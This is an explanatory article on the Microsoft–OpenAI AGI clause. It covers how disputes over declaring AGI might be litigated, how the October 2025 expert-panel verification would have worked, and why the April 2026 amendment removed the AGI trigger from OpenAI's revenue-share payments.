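The Delaware Supreme Court decided a large dispute over milestone payments in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). The case is only a comparison, since Delaware law may not have governed the AGI clause.

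In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a surgical robot startup. It paid $3.4 billion in cash and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached certain milestones, including clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Johnson & Johnson promised to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestones. It reached none of them, and Auris's former shareholders sued (Arnold & Porter, *Efforts and Earnouts*, 2026).

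In September 2024, Delaware judge Lori Will ruled that Johnson & Johnson had broken its promise and used fraud to get Auris to sign. She awarded the shareholders more than $1 billion, and the state's Supreme Court upheld most of her decision in January 2026. According to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, the ruling matters for contracts that require a buyer to pursue milestones but give it discretion over how. Johnson & Johnson had that discretion, but the courts still examined its conduct and held it liable.

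The Supreme Court did reverse one part of Will's ruling. The contract had tied a milestone to a particular route to FDA approval. That route later became unavailable, and Will had used the implied covenant to require Johnson & Johnson to try another. The Supreme Court refused to add that obligation. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* (2026) describes the decision as clarifying the covenant's "narrow limits". The reversal cost the shareholders about $300 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Plain Language of Merger Agreement* (2026). Selendy Gay (2026), the shareholders' law firm, puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

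That reversal would have made it harder for either company to persuade a court to update the AGI clause. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote their definition in 2019, before GPT-3 existed. By 2025, either might have wanted it to cover something different, such as a group of models working together. A Delaware judge would probably have refused to change it because the companies could have written that into the contract themselves.

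The Johnson & Johnson case was easier in one important way. The FDA's decisions settled whether the robots had reached the milestone, so the judge only had to decide whether the company had tried hard enough. No regulator certifies AGI, so a court hearing a case about the AGI clause might have had to decide whether the milestone had been reached. OpenAI also stood to gain by announcing success, whereas Johnson & Johnson saved money if the robots failed.

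### Two declarations in court

Suppose OpenAI tests a new system on the work of 40 office occupations, and it outperforms professionals at 60 percent of that work. The directors meet three times, question the researchers and declare AGI. Their emails show they believe it. But office occupations like these account for only 45 percent of all wages, and the system cannot do physical work. Measured by wages, it outperforms people at 27 percent of all work (60 percent of 45 percent), well short of "most".

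OpenAI could reply that the definition should cover only work that people do on a computer, but it contains no such limit. If the judge had to apply the definition independently, Microsoft would probably win. If the contract made the board's honest answer final, OpenAI would probably win despite its weak evidence. The case would be closest if the contract required the board's decision to be *reasonable*. Microsoft would argue that no reasonable board would have ignored more than half of the economy, and OpenAI would stress how carefully the directors had made their decision.

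Now suppose the two companies' talks over revenue have stalled. An OpenAI executive tells the directors that a declaration would force Microsoft to compromise. The next morning, without looking at any tests, the directors declare a coding agent to be AGI. OpenAI then offers to withdraw the declaration if Microsoft accepts a smaller share of OpenAI's revenue.

Microsoft should win this case under almost any version of the contract. The offer would especially damage OpenAI's case, because a system's abilities do not change when Microsoft agrees to take less money. Proving the motive would be harder if the executives had discussed it only by phone, but Microsoft could still point to the missing tests.

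| What the contract requires of the board | Honest declaration, weak evidence | Declaration made for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| An honest decision | OpenAI probably wins | Microsoft wins if it can prove the motive |
| A reasonable decision | Could go either way | Microsoft almost certainly wins |
| A correct decision | Microsoft probably wins | Microsoft wins, because a coding agent does not meet the definition |

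The leverage case is harder if the system really is AGI. If the contract required only a correct decision, the board's motive would not matter, and OpenAI would be entitled to its declaration. If the contract relied on the board's good faith, a judge might cancel the declaration because of how the directors had made it. But the directors could then hold a proper meeting, look at the evidence and declare AGI again, so Microsoft might gain only a few months.

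Even with a strong case, the length of a lawsuit would have been a serious problem for Microsoft. Windows Central reported in 2025 that Microsoft could sue over a premature declaration but might then spend a very long time in court. The Johnson & Johnson judgment became final almost seven years after the company bought Auris and about 16 months after the trial judge ruled. An OpenAI model would be out of date long before a dispute of that length ended.

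Microsoft would therefore have asked for a preliminary injunction, an order requiring OpenAI to keep supplying new models until the case was over. To get one, it would have had to show that it was likely to win and that money could not make up for the harm in the meantime. The judge would have had to form a first view within weeks, before most of the expert evidence was ready. That ruling might have settled the dispute in practice, because Microsoft would have had to negotiate without new models if it lost, and OpenAI would have had to negotiate while supplying its best system to a competitor if it lost.

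## What did the October 2025 agreement change, and what could the expert panel decide?

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an agreement that took the final decision about AGI away from OpenAI. The company could still declare that it had built AGI, but an independent panel of experts then had to verify the declaration. The agreement also reduced what Microsoft stood to lose, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even for models developed after AGI.

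The companies have not published the agreement. The day after the joint announcement, Microsoft (2025) attached the announcement to a securities filing, but not the agreement. The terms below therefore come from the announcement, which OpenAI also published, and from details Nadella and Altman added publicly that week. These terms applied until the companies amended the agreement in April 2026.

### What verified AGI would have ended

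| Term | Would verified AGI have ended it? | Latest end date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | No | 2032 |
| The exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Yes | 2030 |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research | Yes | 2030 |
| Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API | Yes | 2030 |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Yes, but with payments spread over a longer period | 2030 |
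| Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI itself | No | None announced |
| Limits on computing power for Microsoft models that use OpenAI's technology | Yes, perhaps as soon as OpenAI declared AGI | None announced |
| Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI | No | None |
| OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services | No | None announced |

The joint announcement gives the 2030 date only for research. On an earnings call on 29 October, Nadella told investors that the revenue share, the exclusive rights and Azure's exclusivity would continue "until AGI or through 2030", according to the transcript from Microsoft (2025).

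Some accounts give 2032 instead, including Lockwood's technical summary of the deal, which uses that date for the exclusive rights. Brad Gerstner, an investor who hosts the podcast BG2, made the same mistake when he interviewed both chief executives the day after the call. In that episode, *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*, Altman corrected him about Azure and gave the date as 2030. Gerstner also said 2032 for the revenue share, and Nadella replied only that it ran to AGI or "till the end of the term". Nadella's prepared remarks to investors are better evidence than that reply.

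An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Azure's exclusivity covered "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. In a joint February 2026 statement, the companies said customers could buy access to these APIs from either of them, but the requests had to run on Azure. OpenAI said this applied even to products it developed with Amazon. If the expert panel had verified AGI, OpenAI could have moved this business to any cloud.

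Microsoft would also have lost its exclusive rights to the models but kept the right to use them. It could have put a new OpenAI model into Copilot in 2031, but Google might have had a licence to the same model. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm that follows the company, quoted the view that the deal "punts into the long grass" any loss of Microsoft's *exclusive* access. The deal did postpone any loss of access, but exclusivity still depended on AGI.

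The companies' announcement described the trigger in three ways. Exclusivity lasted "until" AGI, the research rights and the revenue share lasted until the panel "verifies" AGI, and the limits on computing power applied "prior to AGI being declared". On a literal reading, OpenAI could have lifted those limits by declaring AGI, even if the panel then rejected the declaration. The contract may well have used a single trigger, since companies draft contracts more carefully than blog posts.

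### Research rights and model weights

The announcement defines "research IP" as the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models and systems. Microsoft's rights to research IP would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft kept its rights to model architecture, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and model weights, none of which were research IP. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the right software can run the model.

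*Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025), an Ars Technica article, wrongly applied the earlier deadline to weights, architecture and code. Microsoft would then apparently have lost the models themselves at verified AGI, rather than the methods for making new ones, as the announced terms provided.

As an exception, the earlier deadline did apply to models that OpenAI kept for its own use, because research IP included "models intended for internal deployment or research only". Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, concluded that Microsoft could use even these models until the deadline, but Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reported that Microsoft would not get the weights of models OpenAI considered research. Field's interpretation fits the text better, because the companies listed internal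 models as an example of something Microsoft had rights to. But the passage is confusing, and Lockwood also complains that the terms are unclear.

The exception may have left a gap in Microsoft's protection. If OpenAI had built an AGI in 2028 and used it only for its own research, Microsoft would have had access to it through its research rights. Those rights would have ended when the panel verified AGI, leaving Microsoft without access until OpenAI released the system. If OpenAI had put the same system into ChatGPT, Microsoft's model and product rights would have covered it through 2032.

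According to Field, Altman said on the day of the announcement that OpenAI aimed to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which would be a system of this kind. OpenAI might well have preferred to keep it to itself.

Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI also came with "appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say what these were or who would decide whether they were appropriate. If OpenAI had that power, it could have delayed Microsoft's access on safety grounds, and Microsoft would have had trouble telling a real concern from a commercial one.

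### Microsoft's freedom to build AGI

The agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the earlier deal had barred Microsoft from its own AGI research. This supports the broader account of the ban, in which it covered more than work based on OpenAI's technology. The earlier deal had also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train any model. Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI group, called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Nine days after the new agreement was announced, he introduced a superintelligence team.

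Microsoft still faced a narrower limit if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared. Its models were then subject to "compute thresholds", which the companies described as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Field describes the thresholds as a limitation, and they make sense only as an upper limit. Edwards wrote that the models "must exceed" them, but that would have required Microsoft to build enormous models.

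The ceiling probably had little effect in 2025, but it could have mattered by 2028 or 2029 if the leading laboratories kept training larger models. Microsoft therefore also stood to gain from a declaration, which would have let it use OpenAI's existing technology in models of any size. The gain is hard to estimate because the companies did not publish the thresholds.

### The rest of the bargain

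In return for approving OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft received its 27 percent stake, worth roughly ten times its investment, and a commitment from OpenAI to spend $250 billion on Azure. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that Microsoft had traded away cloud exclusivity, which it was "struggling to meet anyway", for long-term access to the technology.

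OpenAI gained some freedoms immediately, whether or not it ever built AGI. It could develop products with other companies and run them on other clouds, as long as they were not APIs. It could sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud. It could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met capability criteria. Microsoft's rights no longer extended to OpenAI's consumer hardware, such as the device it was developing with the former Apple designer Jony Ive.

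### How the panel would have worked

The companies described the procedure in one sentence of the announcement. OpenAI first had to declare AGI, and the panel then had to verify the declaration. If the panel agreed, the research rights and the revenue share ended; otherwise both continued, but not beyond 2030.

Nothing the companies published allowed Microsoft or the panel to start the process. The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, which Microsoft had feared during the negotiations, but it could do nothing if OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it. In 2024, Musk had accused OpenAI's board of having every reason to delay a declaration, and the panel did not address that complaint.

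OpenAI would usually have had a financial reason to declare AGI, because otherwise it would have had to keep paying Microsoft. It might still have stayed silent to avoid attention from regulators or to keep Microsoft's models under the compute thresholds. Neither Microsoft nor the public could have asked the panel to decide whether AGI had been reached.

It is also unclear who within OpenAI would have declared AGI. Under the old terms, the nonprofit's board made that decision. After the restructuring, the nonprofit and the new public benefit corporation each had a board, and the companies wrote only that "OpenAI" would declare AGI. In February 2026, they said the definition and the process were unchanged, without describing either.

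The word "verify" suggests that the panel would have accepted or rejected a particular declaration. The companies did not mention any power to attach conditions, choose a different date or name a different system. They also did not say what OpenAI could do after a rejection. If OpenAI could declare AGI again a month later with a slightly better model, it could keep trying until the panel agreed. A one-year waiting period, for example, would have made OpenAI much more careful about its first attempt.

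### What the companies never disclosed

| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Who would sit on the panel? | No names |
| Who would appoint them? | Gerstner said the two companies would |
| How sure did the panel have to be? | Nothing |
| What could it see and test? | Nothing |
| How long did it have? | Gerstner said it had to decide relatively quickly |
| Could either company appeal? | Nothing |

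Edwards noted on the day of the announcement that details were missing. Field asked OpenAI for more information, but the company declined. Almost everything known beyond the announcement comes from one question in the BG2 interview, where Gerstner told the two chief executives, "you guys basically select a jury who's got to make a relatively quick decision".

Neither executive corrected Gerstner, although Altman had corrected him about Azure a few minutes earlier. Gerstner also owned OpenAI shares and may have known more about the deal than most journalists. But he introduced his description with "it sounds like", and neither executive confirmed it. Altman accused him of trying to "make some drama between us", and both executives said having a process was a good idea.

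Joint appointment would be normal in a commercial contract. Commonly, each side chooses one member, and those two choose a third. If the AGI panel had worked this way, the third member would often have had the deciding vote, and the companies might have argued for months over who that should be. Contracts usually name an outside body to appoint the third member if the sides cannot agree.

### Was the panel an expert or an arbitrator?

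Companies often let a specialist settle a narrow factual question, an arrangement lawyers call expert determination. When one company buys another, for example, the price may depend on the value of the acquired company's inventory, and the contract may name an accounting firm to resolve disputes about that value. The accountants can rely on their own knowledge and usually do not have to hold a hearing. They decide what the inventory is worth, but not whether the seller committed fraud or how much the buyer should receive in damages.

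An arbitrator is more like a private judge. Both sides present evidence and arguments, and the arbitrator can usually interpret the contract, decide whether someone broke it and award money. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, the winner can ask a US court to turn the award into a judgment. The court can refuse only on narrow grounds, such as corruption, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers under the contract, so an ordinary mistake is not enough.

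An expert's decision normally gets its force from the contract alone, so a company may have to sue for breach of contract to enforce it. Courts generally will not redo the expert's work, but they may intervene if the expert acted in bad faith or answered a different question from the one in the contract. The details depend on the contract and its governing law.

Courts look mainly at the powers a contract grants, so the name "expert panel" does not settle whether the panel's members were experts or arbitrators. The published description fits expert determination better than arbitration, since the panel had one question to answer and no announced power to award money or interpret the rest of the agreement. But the companies could have made the members arbitrators without mentioning it in a blog post.

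The difference would have mattered most if the companies disagreed about the definition of AGI. Suppose a system outperformed people at work that accounted for 55 percent of all wages but only 40 percent of all working hours, because it was best at well-paid office jobs. It would do "most economically valuable work" if the contract measured value by wages, but not if it measured work by hours. Experts in AI could establish the two percentages, but choosing between them would require interpreting the contract.

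An arbitrator could have made that choice, and a court would have had little power to change it. If the panel could decide only facts, Microsoft might have asked a court to interpret the definition first. The dispute could then have become the kind of lawsuit the companies were trying to avoid when they designed the panel to settle it quickly.

The companies could have prevented this by adding a few sentences to the contract, for instance to specify wages as the measure or to give the panel explicit power to interpret the definition. They may have done so, but the February 2026 statement that the definition was unchanged makes a detailed new measure less likely.

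### Could the panel have given a reliable answer?

Even with an agreed measure, the panel would have needed to know how certain it had to be. Suppose it chose 100 work tasks at random, weighted by their economic value, and the system beat professionals on 54 of them. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be below half. If the panel had no prior opinion about the true figure, it could conclude that the system had roughly an 80 percent chance of outperforming professionals at most of the work.

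On the same evidence, the panel would have verified AGI if the standard were "more likely than not", but refused if it had to be 95 percent sure. Testing 1,000 tasks would have reduced the margin of error to about 3 points, and a score of 54 percent would then have met either standard. But finding professionals to do 1,000 tasks and judges to compare the results would have been slow and expensive, and the panel reportedly had to decide quickly.

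The choice of tasks matters too, because AI systems can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. On the earnings call, Nadella called this "jagged intelligence" and predicted it would last a long time. If OpenAI had selected the tasks, it could have chosen those where its system was strongest, whereas Microsoft would have had the opposite incentive.

The panel might also have needed accountants. Edwards describes the $100 billion profit test as something the companies had "previously" agreed on, but the announcement does not mention whether they dropped it. If it was still part of the contract, the panel may have had to assess a forecast of OpenAI's profits over many years, and people who are good at testing AI systems are not necessarily good at that.

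The panel's independence would have been difficult to ensure because few people understand the most advanced AI systems well, and many of them own shares in an AI company, have worked for one or have taken its research money. The United Nations had a similar problem with its own AI panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

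The companies would have needed rules about AGI panel members' past employment, shareholdings and research grants. The rules would have had to cover ties to competitors as well, since a Google employee might prefer to see OpenAI fail. The companies might also have considered how to pay the members. If OpenAI and Microsoft had split the pay equally, the panel would have had less reason to favour either, though it could still have preferred an answer that pleased both.

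The panel's hardest problem may have been access to evidence, because OpenAI would have controlled most of it. Almost a year after the agreement, outside evaluators were still negotiating for access to AI companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman and Amodei had both said they would welcome such evaluators, but this did not settle which models the evaluators could test.

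OpenAI did give another body written rights to information at about the same time. A memorandum with California's attorney general gave Zico Kolter, who chaired OpenAI's safety committee, "full observation rights" at the for-profit company's board meetings and access to its information about safety decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter was the only person named in the memorandum besides the attorney general. His committee was less independent than the AGI panel was supposed to be, because all its members sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but outsiders knew who led it and what he was entitled to see.

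Microsoft could have helped fill this gap. If its research rights covered OpenAI's internal models, its engineers could have tested the system and looked for ordinary work it did badly. The panel would then have had evidence from both companies, provided its procedure allowed Microsoft to submit any. Microsoft would have had to run these tests before verification, because it would have lost those rights afterward.

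### What the date of a declaration was worth

OpenAI would gain from an early verification because it would stop owing Microsoft a share of its new revenue. Press reports put that share at 20 percent. In the BG2 interview, Gerstner cited reports that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13 billion, a figure Altman called too low. At that level, the payments would total $2.6 billion a year. At $50 billion in annual revenue, they would total $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day.

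If revenue had stayed at $50 billion a year and the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, OpenAI would have avoided $30 billion in payments for 2028 through 2030. Verification at the end of 2029 would have saved it only $10 billion. If revenue had grown, an early date would have been worth even more. By the end of 2030, verification would have had almost no effect, because the revenue share and the other terms linked to AGI were due to expire anyway.

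The announcement adds that "payments will be made over a longer period of time". The simplest interpretation is that verification would have stopped new debts, but OpenAI would still have paid what it owed on earlier revenue, on a slower schedule. In that case, OpenAI might have kept paying Microsoft for years after the panel's decision. The companies did not publish the schedule.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reduced the conflict somewhat. If OpenAI had kept an extra $10 billion a year and become worth that much more, Microsoft's 27 percent stake would have risen in value by about $2.7 billion, still leaving Microsoft about $7.3 billion worse off before taxes. Microsoft would have preferred a late date, but less strongly than under the old agreement, when it had a capped claim on profits and no ordinary shares.

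Microsoft's reported income from OpenAI is much larger than these figures, but most of it probably did not depend on AGI. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). It then made about $10 billion in a single quarter, nearly 11 percent of its revenue, as 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reported. Both totals combine revenue share payments with other business, including OpenAI's purchases of computing power, and Microsoft has not published a full breakdown. OpenAI's promise to buy Azure services would have remained binding after a declaration of AGI.

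Besides affecting the revenue share, an early verification would have let OpenAI sell its API through Amazon and Google and stop sharing its research methods with Microsoft, which was now free to build a competing AGI. These benefits are harder to value than the revenue-share payments, but they could have been worth more if Microsoft had been close to catching up.

Microsoft would also have benefited from delay while the panel worked. The revenue share continued until the panel *verified* AGI, so unless the contract backdated the decision, six months of deliberation would have brought Microsoft another $5 billion at the same level of revenue. Microsoft would have had good reason to ask for more tests and object to proposed members. OpenAI would have wanted a strict deadline, so it matters that none was published.

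The two chief executives again took public positions that suited their companies. Nadella told investors that he did not think AGI, as the contract defined it, was "ever going to be achieved anytime soon". Altman, in Field's account, described AGI as a process over a number of years that "we're in the middle of", and preferred to set a goal for an automated researcher. The Decoder noted that he left it unclear whether such a researcher would count as AGI. If AGI arrives gradually, as Altman said, no single date would have been clearly correct, but the panel's decision would still have ended the payments on a particular date.

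## Why was the AGI trigger removed in April 2026, and does anything still depend on AGI?

The AGI terms that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the agreement so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress. They also ended the exclusive rights that Microsoft would have lost at AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research may still depend on AGI, but the companies did not mention those rights when they announced the change.

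On 27 February, two months before the AGI trigger was removed, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing, according to GeekWire. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that the news did not affect their own deal. In the version OpenAI (2026) published, the companies wrote that they had changed neither their definition of AGI nor the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it. They added that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue had always included sales made through other cloud providers, so Microsoft would earn something from the Amazon partnership too.

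The companies may have brought up AGI because of a news report two days earlier. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cited a report by The Information that $35 billion of Amazon's investment might depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or going public. Microsoft's shareholders could reasonably have wondered whether OpenAI now had separate definitions of AGI for Microsoft and Amazon.

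### The April terms

OpenAI's (2026) short announcement of 27 April gives the terms in five bullet points. The table lists them beside the October terms that the companies left out.

| Term | What the companies announced in April | Does it depend on AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Non-exclusive, through 2032 | No |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap | No |
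| Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI | Ended | No |
| Cloud services | OpenAI can serve all its products on any cloud, but they ship first on Azure | No |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research | Nothing | Unknown |
| Limits on computing power for Microsoft models that use OpenAI's technology | Nothing | Unknown |
| The expert panel | Nothing | Unknown |

Until April Microsoft's licence had been exclusive. OpenAI can now grant the same rights to Google or Amazon.

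Azure's remaining privilege is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's products "ship first on Azure", but the companies gave no minimum head start, so one day might be enough. The privilege also doesn't apply if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. Read literally, that oddly requires Microsoft to be both unable and unwilling. Foley (2026), a veteran technology journalist now at Directions on Microsoft, took it to mean unable *or* unwilling in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, which makes more sense.

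### "Independent of OpenAI's technology progress"

The April announcement does not contain the terms "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence". Commentators relied on one phrase to conclude that the AGI clause no longer applied. The companies wrote that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Willison qualified his conclusion with "as far as I can tell", and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, was more confident, arguing that technology progress "under any reasonable logic includes AGI".

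This interpretation is almost certainly right for the payments, because a finding of AGI was the only technical event known to affect them. But the companies applied the phrase only to the payments. Microsoft's exclusive rights stopped depending on AGI because those rights ended.

The October terms already ended the payments by 2030, so the new terms did not change the latest possible end date. Field is wrong to contrast the new end date of 2030 with payments that would otherwise have continued "in perpetuity". She also writes that there is no longer an independent panel, which may be true, but the companies did not announce it.

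### What may have survived

It is open to debate whether Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research still end at verified AGI, as they did under the October agreement.

An amendment normally changes only the terms it deals with. If this one did not change the research rights, those rights still end at verified AGI, and the panel must still exist to verify it. OpenAI also had good reason to keep this term, because Microsoft was building its own advanced models and OpenAI probably did not want to share its methods with a competitor for longer than it had to.

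On the other hand, the companies said they were simplifying the partnership, and keeping a panel of experts only to decide when Microsoft must lose access to OpenAI's research would fit poorly with that aim. They also didn't mention AGI in April, although they had named it explicitly in February when they wanted people to know that its definition was unchanged.

But that omission is weak evidence. The companies also left out OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and nobody concluded that OpenAI had been released from it. The research term probably survived, since ending it would have taken a deliberate change and the companies announced none. The limits on computing power probably survived for the same reason. Both conclusions are guesses about a contract that outsiders have not seen.

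Microsoft's annual report suggests that little money still depends on AGI, but it does not show that every AGI term has gone. In its *Form 10-K* (2026), for the year to June, Microsoft writes that it extended the partnership in October 2025 and April 2026, that it will continue to receive revenue share payments, and that it holds rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure". Neither that description nor the accounting note on OpenAI mentions AGI, the panel or research rights, though the word "including" leaves room for rights that Microsoft did not list. If a declaration of AGI could still cost Microsoft billions of dollars, its lawyers would probably have wanted to warn investors.

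The answer may eventually appear in OpenAI's securities filing. The company confidentially submitted paperwork for a public offering to the American securities regulator in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A company must publish this document before it sells shares to the public, and usually has to attach its most important contracts, although it can black out some passages.

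If the research term did survive, OpenAI would gain much less from declaring AGI than it would have under the October agreement. It could cut Microsoft off from its methods and internal research models before 2030, but it would save nothing on the revenue share. A declaration might also help Microsoft, because it could lift the limits on computing power for models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology.

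### What each company gave up

Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products on its cloud, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI lost that income and the chance to end its own payments to Microsoft early by reaching AGI, and in return it got the cap on those payments.

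The companies did not announce the size of the cap. Two weeks later The Information reported that it was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure (*OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion*, 2026).

At the reported rate of 20 percent, OpenAI would reach a cap of $38 billion after earning $190 billion. With revenue of $50 billion a year, that would take a little under four years. The payments would end soon afterward anyway, so the cap would make little difference. With $100 billion a year, it would take less than two years. These estimates assume that the count started from zero in April 2026, and OpenAI would reach the cap sooner if earlier payments count toward it.

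Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. This implies that OpenAI would otherwise have paid $135 billion, which at a 20 percent revenue share requires $675 billion of revenue in less than five years. The estimate therefore depends on very fast growth. It also assumes that no finding of AGI would have ended the payments before the end of 2030.

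With growth like that, the cap was probably worth more to OpenAI than the AGI trigger. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $30 billion in the third. If the panel had verified AGI at the end of the third year, OpenAI would have paid $60 billion under the old terms. With the cap, payments stop at $38 billion, about three months into the third year. OpenAI would have done better under the old terms only if the panel had verified AGI before then, and the panel might not have agreed to.

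Microsoft's reasons for accepting a limit that could cost it $97 billion are less clear. It may not have believed the growth forecasts. It also owned about 25 percent of OpenAI by June 2026, so its stake would gain about $24 billion if keeping an extra $97 billion made OpenAI worth that much more. And it no longer had to worry that a panel would end the payments in, say, 2028.

Microsoft also needed OpenAI to stay solvent. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders early in 2026. That share, about $281 billion, is more than seven times the reported cap. OpenAI needs to be able to raise money to pay for those orders, and it could do that more easily with fewer restrictions and smaller payments to Microsoft.

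### The conflict over Amazon

OpenAI's deal with Amazon is the best-supported explanation for the end of exclusivity. In February the two companies agreed to build a "Stateful Runtime Environment", a service for AI agents that keep track of their earlier work, and offer it through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models. Microsoft's exclusive right covered only stateless requests, which are handled without memory of earlier ones.

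The two kinds of service are difficult to separate. For example, an agent on Amazon's platform could spend a week processing an insurance claim. Amazon can store the documents and a record of the agent's progress, but the agent also has to consult an OpenAI model hundreds of times, and each request might look much like the stateless kind. Stateless requests still had to run on Azure, so Amazon would have been investing $50 billion in OpenAI while some of its customers' requests ran on Microsoft's computers.

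Microsoft said publicly that it was excited about the partnership and that its contract with OpenAI had "always contemplated" such deals. But the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had privately considered suing because the Amazon deal might breach its contract, according to a summary in Chinese by 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. Foley confirms that Microsoft "made some noises" about a dispute but did not go to court.

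The April amendment removed the problem. The same day, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that OpenAI's models would reach Bedrock customers within a few weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI had renegotiated with Microsoft.

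This explains the timing and the end of Azure's exclusivity, but not why the companies also separated OpenAI's payments from AGI. Amazon needed permission to sell OpenAI's models but had no obvious reason to care when OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would end.

### A public offering and predictable payments

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public fits that part of the amendment better. Anyone buying shares would want to know how much of OpenAI's revenue would go to Microsoft. Under the October terms, that depended on whether and in which year a panel with no announced members would find that OpenAI had built AGI. After April, an investor could work it out from a percentage, a cap and an end date. OpenAI filed its confidential paperwork for the share sale on or shortly before 8 June, about six weeks after the amendment.

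The Information similarly reported that the cap could help OpenAI make a stronger case to investors. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO* notes that OpenAI had also reportedly named its close ties with Microsoft as a risk ahead of the offering. The evidence is still circumstantial. Unlike with the 2019 deal, no internal emails about the April negotiations have come out. Neither company has said that it dropped the trigger to help the offering.

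In the announcement, the companies cited "flexibility, certainty" and "greater predictability". Companies say this sort of thing about most contracts, but here it matches what Microsoft had wanted since at least 2025, when it worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. OpenAI also needed predictable payments because it wanted to sell shares, so predictability and the public offering are compatible explanations.

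Microsoft may also have cared less about exclusivity by then, since exclusive rights to OpenAI's models were worth most when no other company had anything as good. It had invested $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, and in April it released several AI models of its own. Foley's colleague David Berry thought the amendment reduced Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI and let it offer customers the best models from several companies. Another colleague, Wes Miller, suggested that neither partner was clearly in the lead anymore, and that a looser deal might help with regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in.

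### Did Amazon's investment depend on AGI?

Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion by the end of March 2026 and another $35 billion later. The agreement for the second payment, *Equity Commitment* (2026), is public, unlike Microsoft's contract, because Amazon attached it to a securities filing. But the agreement's most interesting definition is blacked out.

Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but it would have to buy them all if OpenAI listed its shares publicly or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. The definition of that term is redacted. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes a later Amazon report that describes the event only as "OpenAI meeting specified milestones".

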